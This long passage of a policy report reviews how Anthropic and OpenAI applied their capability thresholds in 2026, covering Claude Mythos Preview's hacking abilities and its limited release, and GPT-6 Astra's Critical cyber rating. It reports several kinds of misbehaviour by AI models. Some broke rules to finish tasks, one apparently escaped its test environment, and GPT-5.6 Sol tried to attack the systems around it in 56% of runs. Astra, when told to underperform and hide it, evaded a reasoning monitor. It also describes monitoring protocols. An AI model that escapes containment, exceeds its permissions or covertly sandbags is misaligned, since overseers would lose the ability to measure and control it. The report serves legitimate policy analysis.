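Two weeks after publishing the sabotage report, Anthropic removed the threshold. Version 3.0 of its policy drops the written argument about sabotage that the old threshold required, though Risk Reports cover some of the same material. A model met the new threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The old policy had used this as the working definition of a higher threshold with much more demanding safeguards.

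In its first Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. When METR published the review in May, it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. The new policy did not require an outside review at that stage, so Anthropic had again done more than it had to.

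Anthropic then had trouble deciding what the new threshold meant. In April, it clarified that it meant the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, since doubling the research work need not double the progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined improvement of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81 times, so the pace has doubled if AI improves 81-fold in a single year.

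In July, Anthropic added that a model would not cross the threshold merely by making progress much faster than it would otherwise have been, if other factors slowed research down and the overall pace stayed constant. Anthropic gave a fair reason for the change: it wanted to detect self-reinforcing progress. It also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But the change ruled out one way of crossing the threshold just as Anthropic was getting close to it.

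Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the new definition among its changes. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its progress, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated 1.97 from one set of its figures.

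METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, took METR's public findings to suggest that they had.

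The rule-out test in version 2.2 would have required Anthropic to apply the stricter safeguards once a threshold crossing was plausible. The July 2026 version did not require this until Anthropic made a determination, which it did in November based on its forecasts.

### The argument that precaution weakens thresholds

Threshold discipline is the practice of determining whether a model has crossed a threshold and then doing what the policy prescribes. Anthropic's experience suggests an argument that precautionary ratings undermine this practice:

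1. Once a developer has applied the stricter safeguards, it has little reason to find out whether the model needed them.
2. If nobody finds out, outsiders learn nothing from the rating, and the threshold loses its meaning.
3. Developers take this precaution only where the stricter safeguards are cheap.
4. When they approach a threshold with expensive safeguards, they rewrite the rule.
5. Thresholds therefore bind developers only where they were willing to act anyway.

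If this is right, a long record of precautionary ratings is no evidence that a company will keep its promises when they become costly.

### Do developers stop looking?

Anthropic never settled Claude Opus 4's rating, which fits the claim that developers lose interest in whether a model crosses a threshold. But Google DeepMind followed up and determined that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was below its critical level, and OpenAI later resolved a precautionary cybersecurity rating for GPT-6 Astra.

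Anthropic still made some effort to find an answer, since it supported the laboratory trial. The question in biology therefore remains unanswered at least as much because tests are slow and imprecise as because of a lack of interest.

A positive-proof rule would give developers even less reason to investigate, because a developer could avoid the stricter safeguards by not looking for proof that its model is dangerous. Under a rule-out test, it can avoid them only by showing that the model is safe, so it has a reason to run good tests before release. That incentive disappears once the developer stops trying to show this and applies the safeguards, but a deadline for settling the model's rating would restore it.

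### Does the threshold lose its meaning?

In its own review, Anthropic largely concedes this point about outsiders. Saying "we cannot rule it out" did not persuade governments or other companies to act, and they may take the statement even less seriously once developers attach it to every new model. Banking regulators face a related problem, because a cushion above the legal minimum can become the level everyone expects.

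But the uncertainty would have existed without the precautionary rating. If Anthropic had released Opus 4 under ASL-2, it would have had the same test results and no better case for collective action. Its case might even have been weaker, since a company can hardly urge others to take precautions it has not taken itself.

The threshold also continued to determine which of the company's models got classifiers and tighter security. It failed only as a warning to others. Developers could deal with this by announcing two separate findings, one when they can no longer show that a model is below the threshold and another when they have good evidence that it is above. They would apply the safeguards after the first finding and call on others to act only after the second. At present, a phrase like "treating the model as High" doesn't make clear which finding the developer means.

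### Is precaution only for cheap safeguards?

The evidence for this premise comes mostly from Anthropic. The company wrote that it had introduced ASL-3 at reasonable cost, but that the protections for later tiers might be "outright impossible" without collective action. RAND says its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible". Karnofsky thought Anthropic could meet the expected security standard in time only by pausing, possibly for years, or by restricting its models so severely that the effect would be similar.

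According to Karnofsky, staff knew that declaring a model past one of the higher thresholds could be "extremely damaging to the company", and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but an insider is not well placed to rule that out. His account is still the best available evidence that the prospect of damaging consequences distorts the testing that is supposed to trigger them.

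Anthropic's handling of automated AI research fits this pattern. The company volunteered a report on Opus 4.6 when the threshold would have required mainly a report. It declared the far more serious threshold met only after the new policy had made the consequences manageable. Crossing it now commits the company to security research, detailed records of its AI development, tests of whether its models are safe, and reports open to outside review. Anthropic had already put much of this on its Roadmap. It has to pause only in the two situations that depend on its competitors.

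Karnofsky predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about risk once honesty no longer carried such a heavy penalty. The November declaration supports him, because a company that still faced a compulsory pause would have had a strong reason to wait for firmer evidence. The August report is a counterexample, because Anthropic told the public "not yet" while privately finding a crossing plausible, even though the penalty had already gone. Anthropic did let METR read the private version and publish its disagreement, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

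One large exception to the premise is that, by 30 November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is likely to cost it a great deal of business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which presents the company's voluntary actions as steps towards principles for legislation. The pause shows that Anthropic is willing to take expensive precautions. It doesn't show threshold discipline, because Anthropic's policy no longer required the pause and the company can presumably end it, as it began it, at its own discretion.

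### Why Anthropic rewrote the rule

The fourth premise is correct to the extent that Anthropic weakened its commitments before it reached the expensive tiers and cited their difficulty as one reason. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the rewrite as a question of trust, because Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous.

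A commenter on Karnofsky's post had long argued that no AI company could protect its models against state-backed hackers in time, and had correctly predicted that Anthropic would change the requirement before having to meet it. The commenter says Anthropic employees dismissed the warning and repeatedly described the policy as binding. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people that impression, although the policy always allowed for revisions.

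Precautionary ratings probably did not cause the rewrite. Karnofsky began pushing for it in February 2025, three months before Anthropic activated ASL-3. The higher tiers would have been just as expensive without any precautionary ratings. Of the reasons Anthropic gave, only the zone of ambiguity relates to such ratings, and that ambiguity comes from the tests.

The old rule probably would not have held, either. GovAI's researchers wrote that Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, kept it and later used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They preferred the last option because the escape clause would have given Anthropic a reason to understate the risk it was adding. They first reacted negatively to version 3.0, mainly because losing the promise made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more favourable after studying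 the Roadmap and the Risk Reports, but still worried that Anthropic was largely judging its own work and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

### What waiting for proof would have cost

The argument is therefore strongest on the burden of safeguards. Developers do find it easier to be cautious when the burden is small, and Anthropic did loosen a rule that was too burdensome to follow. But both problems would remain if developers stopped giving precautionary ratings.

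In biology, Anthropic activated ASL-3 sixteen months before it first stated firmly that a model had the abilities its weapons threshold describes. If a rule had required positive proof first, Anthropic could have sold several generations of increasingly capable models under ASL-2 in the meantime. The threshold would have had a clearer meaning, but only after the models had become dangerous enough to remove the doubt.

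Karnofsky's remedy is to set goals that a company can reach with effort, because it will then try to meet them instead of arguing that they don't apply. This makes sense for a company's own plans, but the goals it can reach may not be enough to make its models safe, and a policy built on them does nothing about the shortfall. Anthropic acknowledges this. Its recommendations for the industry are stricter than its own plans, and it thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which developers must prove that their models are safe and whether the proof is good enough. GovAI's researchers concluded that if only collective rules can make up the shortfall, Anthropic should be campaigning for them harder than it was.

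## Claude Mythos Preview and limited release, April 2026

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after rewriting its policy, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, and withheld it from general release, largely because of its skill at hacking. The new policy did not require this restriction. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access, for security work only. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos* that the model was the first since OpenAI's GPT-2, in 2019, that a developer had initially withheld from the public entirely.

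### What the model could do

An attacker who finds a flaw in a program still has to write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to do something the program should not allow. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, was good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview could do both.

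Anthropic researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The thousand runs that found it also produced several dozen other findings and cost less than $20,000 in total. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to produce an exploit overnight and had a working one the next morning.

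Outsiders could not check most of these findings, because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic kept the details secret. Security contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

The best independent evidence comes from *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network and estimated that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it.

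| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working exploits for known Firefox flaws | 2 | 181 |
| Reproducing known flaws in open-source software | 67% | 83% |
| Simulated network attack, average steps out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| Simulated network attack, complete runs out of 10 | 0 | 3 |

The Firefox result is less dramatic than it looks because the test left out some of the browser's defences and almost every success relied on the same two flaws. The 181 successes therefore show how reliably the model could write an exploit, not how many ways it had found to break into Firefox. When Anthropic removed those two flaws from the test, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models.

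The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target. But the improvement in writing exploits is well supported. The research group Epoch AI compared scores on about fifteen hacking benchmarks and also found a major advance. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) name this improvement as one of Anthropic's main reasons for the limited release. They were most concerned that the model could combine exploits into a complete attack.

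### Did the policy require the restriction?

It did not. In a footnote to the model's system card, Anthropic wrote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which was in force at the time, has four thresholds. They cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. Unlike OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold, none of them covers hacking by users.

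The four existing thresholds did not rule out a general release either. For known weapons, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview safeguards that it considered at least as strong as ASL-3. It expected the risk from novel weapons to stay low "even if we were to release the model for general availability". It judged the model had not reached the threshold for automated research, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

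Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions the model takes by itself, as very low, but higher than for previous models. The assessment excludes deliberate misuse, such as customers using the model to hack. It also excludes dangers from the model's use outside Anthropic, because so few outsiders had access. Anthropic would probably have had to analyse those dangers before a general release. Limited access made the safety argument easier, but Anthropic did not present it as a condition for meeting the policy.

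Anthropic's footnote covers only the voluntary policy. The company's California compliance framework sorts models into tiers by hacking ability. If Gallagher is right that those tiers impose no binding safeguards, that framework didn't require a limited release either.

The policy allowed for the decision. Anthropic had clarified in April that it might hold back even where the policy did not require it, and this change took effect five days before the announcement. Anthropic wrote that readers had prompted the change, although the company must already have been planning the limited release.

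This makes Mythos Preview the clearest example of an added restriction. It also exposes a gap in Anthropic's main safety policy, which would have let the company sell the model to anyone, even though Anthropic thought the spread of such hacking abilities could have severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security.

The limited release also made it harder to tell when some of the policy's duties applied. When Anthropic publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, it must publish a discussion of how the model changes its risk assessment. It published this discussion on 7 April, after many partners had been using the model for several weeks. The post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company missed its deadline. That depends on whether giving a model to selected partners counts as deploying it publicly.

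### The terms of Project Glasswing

Anthropic called the access programme Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the programme began with eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity, such as looking for flaws in their own systems and testing how well they resist attack. Anthropic monitored their use for signs of hacking but did not block requests for that reason, since defenders often need the same answers as attackers. Anthropic kept the biological safeguards on. It also urged partners not to use the model where a reckless action could do lasting harm, because early versions had sometimes broken rules to finish a task.

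The company offered up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It promised a public report within 90 days. It did not plan to ever release Mythos Preview to the public, but it wanted to release models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to test those safeguards first on a less capable model.

### How access widened

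Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries were joining the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements first. The original partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release.

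One week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model for the general public, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. Anthropic made this possible by withholding the dangerous abilities from ordinary users. Fable 5 passed questions about cybersecurity and biology to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Project Glasswing's partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no clear timeline for offering Mythos 5 more widely.

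The new arrangement lasted three days. On 12 June, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic disabled both for everyone to comply. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials seemed to have learned of a way to bypass the safeguards. According to *US Government orders Anthropic to shut down Fable and Mythos*, Anthropic disagreed with the order and claimed that other public models could already achieve similar results. Anthropic probably meant what people could do with the bypass, not everything Mythos could do. If it did mean everything Mythos could do, rivals had caught up much sooner than it had predicted ten days before.

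Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations, with the government's approval, and Fable 5 for users worldwide. IT Brief New Zealand reported that Fable 5 now sorted cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign, and allowed many defensive tasks. In October, Anthropic opened three levels of trusted access to qualifying security professionals and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them. The public had waited nine weeks for a model of this class, but six months after the announcement, people still had to qualify to use its full hacking abilities.

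### How this differs from raising a tier

Anthropic would have had to write a threshold, choose the safeguards and get its board to approve the change before it could put Mythos Preview in a stricter tier for hacking. A developer can add a restriction without these steps, so it can respond quickly to a danger it did not foresee when it wrote its policy.

A developer can also choose a restriction that suits the particular risk. Classifiers work fairly well against biological weapons because few customers have a good reason to ask how to make them. In cybersecurity, a classifier that stops an attacker from writing an exploit also stops a defender from writing one to find out whether a flaw is serious. Anthropic could give defenders the model's full abilities by choosing who had access.

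The limited release also suited the danger because a software flaw is most dangerous before people install the fix. Giving defenders a few months' head start can prevent attacks even if everyone gets the same abilities afterwards. Delay alone would do much less to protect against biological weapons, because human bodies can't be patched like software.

The drawback is that outsiders have no written standard for when such a restriction should start or end. Anthropic named no test result that would lead it to withhold a model, so nobody could predict whether it would restrict the next one. It made wider release conditional on progress on safeguards but did not specify how much. On 2 June it wrote that adequate safeguards did not exist, and on 9 June it released Fable 5. The statement and the release are compatible, because Fable 5 did not offer the abilities that needed the safeguards. But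 nobody could have known from the April announcement whether such a release would meet the condition. With ASL-3, critics could at least compare Anthropic's conduct with a published rule, as they did over Sonnet 4 and the security standard.

Anthropic gave outsiders something to check in April, when it wrote that future public models with strong hacking abilities would block prohibited uses and, in many or most cases, risky uses that might be legitimate. Fable 5 fitted that plan. The four groups of requests and three levels of access then added detail, so a single decision gradually gained written rules. A developer could provide some of this from the start by announcing, along with the restriction, what evidence would end it and when the developer will next review it. It can also combine a restriction with a tier, as OpenAI did when it staged access to its Astra model.

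### Publicity, unequal access and computing power

Calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises it. The Decoder asked whether Mythos was really too dangerous to release, and GPT-2 had turned out to be harmless. Mowshowitz replies that OpenAI did not know what GPT-2 might do, whereas Anthropic specifically feared that anyone with a credit card could get exploits for nearly all the world's software. The AI Security Institute's tests support him on the model's abilities, but less clearly on the scale of the potential damage. The tests can't establish Anthropic's motives, but the company may well have welcomed the attention and still been right about the danger. Giving up sales also makes a warning more credible than a statement alone.

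The fairness objection is harder to answer. Anthropic chose which defenders got the best tool and started mainly with large American companies, some of which compete with excluded firms in selling security products. Anthropic itself estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such abilities.

Anthropic's main defence is that the partners maintain software that everyone else relies on. For most of the organisations it added in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. When such a partner fixes a flaw, its users are safer without having to use the model themselves. Anthropic also pointed out that people were checking and fixing flaws more slowly than the model was finding them, so thousands of additional users might have added to the backlog without making anyone safer. This is a good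 argument for starting small, but starting small does little for a hospital or city government whose custom software no Glasswing partner will examine. For these organisations, Carlini and colleagues recommended the public models, which could still find many serious flaws.

Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve everyone. Mythos Preview was to cost $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens after the free credits ran out. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost $10 and $50, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. The lower prices fit the suspicion that Mythos Preview was too expensive to run for the general public, although prices are only a rough guide to costs.

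A shortage of computing power would explain why Anthropic gave few customers access to the model, but not why it limited them to cybersecurity, since it could have rationed access with high prices or usage limits. Anthropic also kept withholding the hacking abilities after it put the cheaper model on general sale, when a shortage no longer explained the restriction. Computing costs may have made the decision to withhold Mythos Preview easier, but they are unlikely to have been the main reason.

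## OpenAI's Astra and the "Critical" cyber rating, August 2026

Anthropic had no written threshold for hacking by users when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI had two, the higher of which was called Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model still in development. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold, and on 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

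### Why Critical capability can't wait for a launch

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has Critical capability in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

1. Without human help, it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't know about) "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems.
2. Given only a general goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish.

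OpenAI fears that a single person with such a model could attack military or industrial systems, and that the model could compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure.

OpenAI can leave a doubtful High rating open while it finishes a model, because the safeguards against misuse only have to be ready by release. The Critical level also matters during development, because training and testing such a model are dangerous. Staff often turn off a model's usual protections to measure what it can do, and a model that can break into hardened systems may also escape the one it runs in. OpenAI had learned this from the Hugging Face incident in July, which happened during a test run without the safeguards it uses for customers. OpenAI later concluded that those safeguards would probably have prevented the breach.

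If OpenAI had waited for proof that Astra was Critical, it would have run the most revealing tests under the weaker controls. The framework requires a full round of testing only before deployment, though OpenAI tests a model earlier if its forecasts suggest a severe risk during development. The rule on safeguards during development therefore works only if the company looks for the danger early enough.

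### From doubt to a finding

On 7 August, OpenAI cited internal tests from the previous few days and the judgement of experts, but it published no scores, so outsiders could not check the basis for the doubt. It had reached its conclusion only the night before.

By September, OpenAI had much more evidence, including Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model is given each flaw and its fix and has to write a working exploit. OpenAI suspected that Astra partly remembered the answers. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different known flaw, and used that instead.

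OpenAI therefore built a newer set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra got its own code to run far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous top model. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

The expert-led assessments came closest to the definition of Critical. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system's kernel (its core), along with standard research tools, and asked it to break into each. Experts supervised the work for safety but could not suggest ideas or steer it away from dead ends. Astra took 29 hours to develop a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual defences, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours, according to OpenAI's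 system card.

The security company Irregular also tested both models. Its FrontierCyber challenges involve finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, while CyScenarioBench tests models on long attacks with many stages.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: breaking out of software like that in its internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| OpenAI: reverse engineering programs, within four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
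| Irregular: FrontierCyber | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Irregular: hardest FrontierCyber challenges | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Irregular: CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |

These results show a large improvement, but they fit the definition less neatly than OpenAI's announcement suggests. OpenAI did not specify which condition Astra had met. Its summary resembles the first but leaves out the words "of all severity levels" and "critical". One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" systems, although Astra also found zero-days in mobile phones and cloud databases during Irregular's tests. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, while OpenAI reported that Astra had broken into a hardened browser. The two companies may use "hardened" differently. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular reports that Astra's success rate on the second-hardest group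 of FrontierCyber challenges rose from 17% to 39%, so its lack of success on the hardest ones does not mean the model had stopped improving.

A company that wanted to keep Astra at High could have disputed the meaning of each of these words. OpenAI based its rating more on what the model could do than on the most demanding reading of the text, and independent testers later supported its judgement.

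In December, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). According to the institute's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's design had passed a security review, and the institute had not planted any way in. In April, Mythos Preview had broken into only a small, weakly defended network.

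The institute regards the result as support for the Critical rating of both models. It is particularly useful for the second condition, on which OpenAI's own evidence was thinner, because the models had to find their own route and complete the whole attack. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 also notes that the test was limited because nobody was defending the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the safeguards were off. The lack of safeguards doesn't weaken the rating, which concerns what a model can do without them. The other two limits leave some doubt about how Astra would do against an alert security team. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was worried enough to tell organisations to reassess their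 resilience immediately, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

### Two reasons for one slowdown

OpenAI slowed its research that summer because of both the Hugging Face incident and the Astra rating. Astra had no part in the incident, but OpenAI discussed the two together on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which makes the rating's role in the slowdown easy to overstate. The slowdown began before the rating. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that an OpenAI employee told a security conference in the days before the rating that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

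Much of the paused work was reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from how its attempts are scored.

| Step | Reason | What became of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopped research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet | Incident | Resumed case by case under new controls |
| Paused reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks | Incident | Smaller-scale training resumed first |
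| Held back the largest planned training run | OpenAI gave no single reason | Restarted on 28 August |
| Paused Astra work that fell short of stricter security requirements | Rating | Much of it still on hold on 18 August |
| Monitored every use of Astra with tools | Rating | Similar monitoring for customers at release |

Since the incident, OpenAI had already required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in training or testing. The rating extended this to all of Astra's other tool use inside the company, and the added monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers. The system examines the model's actions and written reasoning. If it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

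On 7 August, OpenAI also announced isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and stronger encryption of Astra's weights. It promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model, and to recommend security controls to outside testers.

OpenAI attributed the best-known measure, the two-week training pause, to the incident, so the pause is poor evidence of what a precautionary rating can achieve. The rating led to narrower but still substantial restrictions on Astra itself.

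### Did the framework require the August steps?

Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing Astra's development "as required by" its framework. The same article quotes a White House official saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the government of the delay. Both descriptions can be right, since the first refers to the slowdown and the second to telling the government about it.

Three passages in the framework bear on the question, and each has a different trigger:

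- If a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, OpenAI will start work on the safeguards.
- If a model has reached Critical capability or OpenAI forecasts that it will, the model needs additional safety and security controls during development.
- For Critical capability, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

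None of these passages mentions a model that OpenAI merely cannot rule out as Critical. On 7 August, however, OpenAI should have expected Astra to cross the threshold, because the model was still in development, its scores had just risen sharply, and OpenAI itself wrote of "preliminary evidence" that it might meet the threshold. The second passage therefore required stricter controls on Astra, although OpenAI could choose which ones. Pausing work that lacked those controls followed from the same duty. OpenAI could have argued that it had made no forecast and so had no duty yet, since a company may be unable to rule out something it considers unlikely, but the evidence made that argument weak.

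OpenAI seems to agree. Its system card states that the framework "requires safeguards even for internal deployment", given Astra's hacking ability and its ability to act autonomously. The mention of autonomy is consistent with OpenAI's argument in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute that hacking ability alone did not trigger safeguards against misalignment. Astra had both abilities, so the framework required these safeguards whether or not hacking ability alone was enough to trigger them.

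Some of OpenAI's steps in August went beyond what its framework required, though the core of its response was obligatory. The framework commits OpenAI to public disclosure for major deployments, but the company announced its doubts about a model it had not yet released. The framework also leaves outside testing largely to the company's judgement.

Whether OpenAI met its duty to halt development is harder to assess. In August, it had not found that Astra was Critical, so a partial pause was defensible. Once it made that finding on 1 September, it could continue development only if it had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI named two dangers that its safeguards had to cover, malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model, and judged the safeguards good enough for release. This may count as a standard, but the framework's detailed appendices describe safeguards only for High models,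 and OpenAI published no comparable list or criteria for Critical ones. It had also restarted its largest training run, for future versions of Astra, four days before it announced the finding.

Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI met the halt requirement or continued without meeting it. If the company failed to follow its framework, it probably did so in September, after the doubt was gone.

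### Had earlier models already crossed the threshold?

Some critics thought the rating came too late. In July, two weeks before OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra, Nolan reported that several AI safety experts believed the models in the Hugging Face incident (GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model) had already reached Critical capability.

Nathan Calvin of Encode said the unreleased model appeared to meet the criteria for Critical, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought the definition, read plainly, covered what the models had done, since they had worked for days without direction and combined several zero-days. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued that if this was not Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked.

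OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers. On 7 August, OpenAI partly answered the questions by saying it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, later evidence mostly supports OpenAI. The model escaped from only one of the 22 targets in OpenAI's internal test and never broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest network. A single successful attack doesn't show that a model can break into "many" well-defended systems. Johnston acknowledged that the words "of all severity levels" left room for dispute, because the definition might require more serious flaws than the ones the models had used.

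OpenAI called Astra the first model it had designated as Critical, so it had not given the unreleased model that rating. Its statements on Astra don't explain why. OpenAI imposed stricter controls on Astra because it could not rule out Critical capability. If it had applied the same test to the unreleased model, which had just broken into another company, it would have needed good evidence to keep that model at High.

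The dispute also exposes a weakness in using benchmark scores to trigger safeguards. A real attack is some of the best evidence of what a model can do, but it doesn't produce a score to compare with a threshold. OpenAI's framework lets its Safety Advisory Group consider all available evidence, so the group was free to reconsider both ratings after the incident.

### Release with limited hacking abilities

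OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September but let only a small group of testers use its strongest hacking abilities. OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through Daybreak Blue, a trusted access programme.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write an exploit demonstrating a flaw with the ordinary safeguards in place, and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. For authorised simulated attacks, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. The safeguards made Astra far less useful to ordinary users for attacking systems, and also less useful for testing their own. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards would block or interrupt some legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

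OpenAI also had to show that the model itself would not start an attack. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face incident and gave the models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, though OpenAI later added to the system card that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

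Monitoring, the second line of defence, had weakened in one respect. In *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI admitted that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. When researchers told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all cases for GPT-5.6 Sol.

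OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect Astra covertly underperforming if the model tried to. This affects future ratings as well as this release, because a low score is useful evidence that a model is below a threshold only if the model was trying. Under the framework, the options are to find a test method that overcomes the problem or to assume a cautious upper limit for the model's true ability. The second option would leave more models in the range where the developer cannot rule out that they have crossed the threshold.

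### Rewriting the framework

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical capability. On 18 August 2026, it told reporters that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then it had a model that might be Critical. In September, it still judged Astra by the 2025 definition of Critical.

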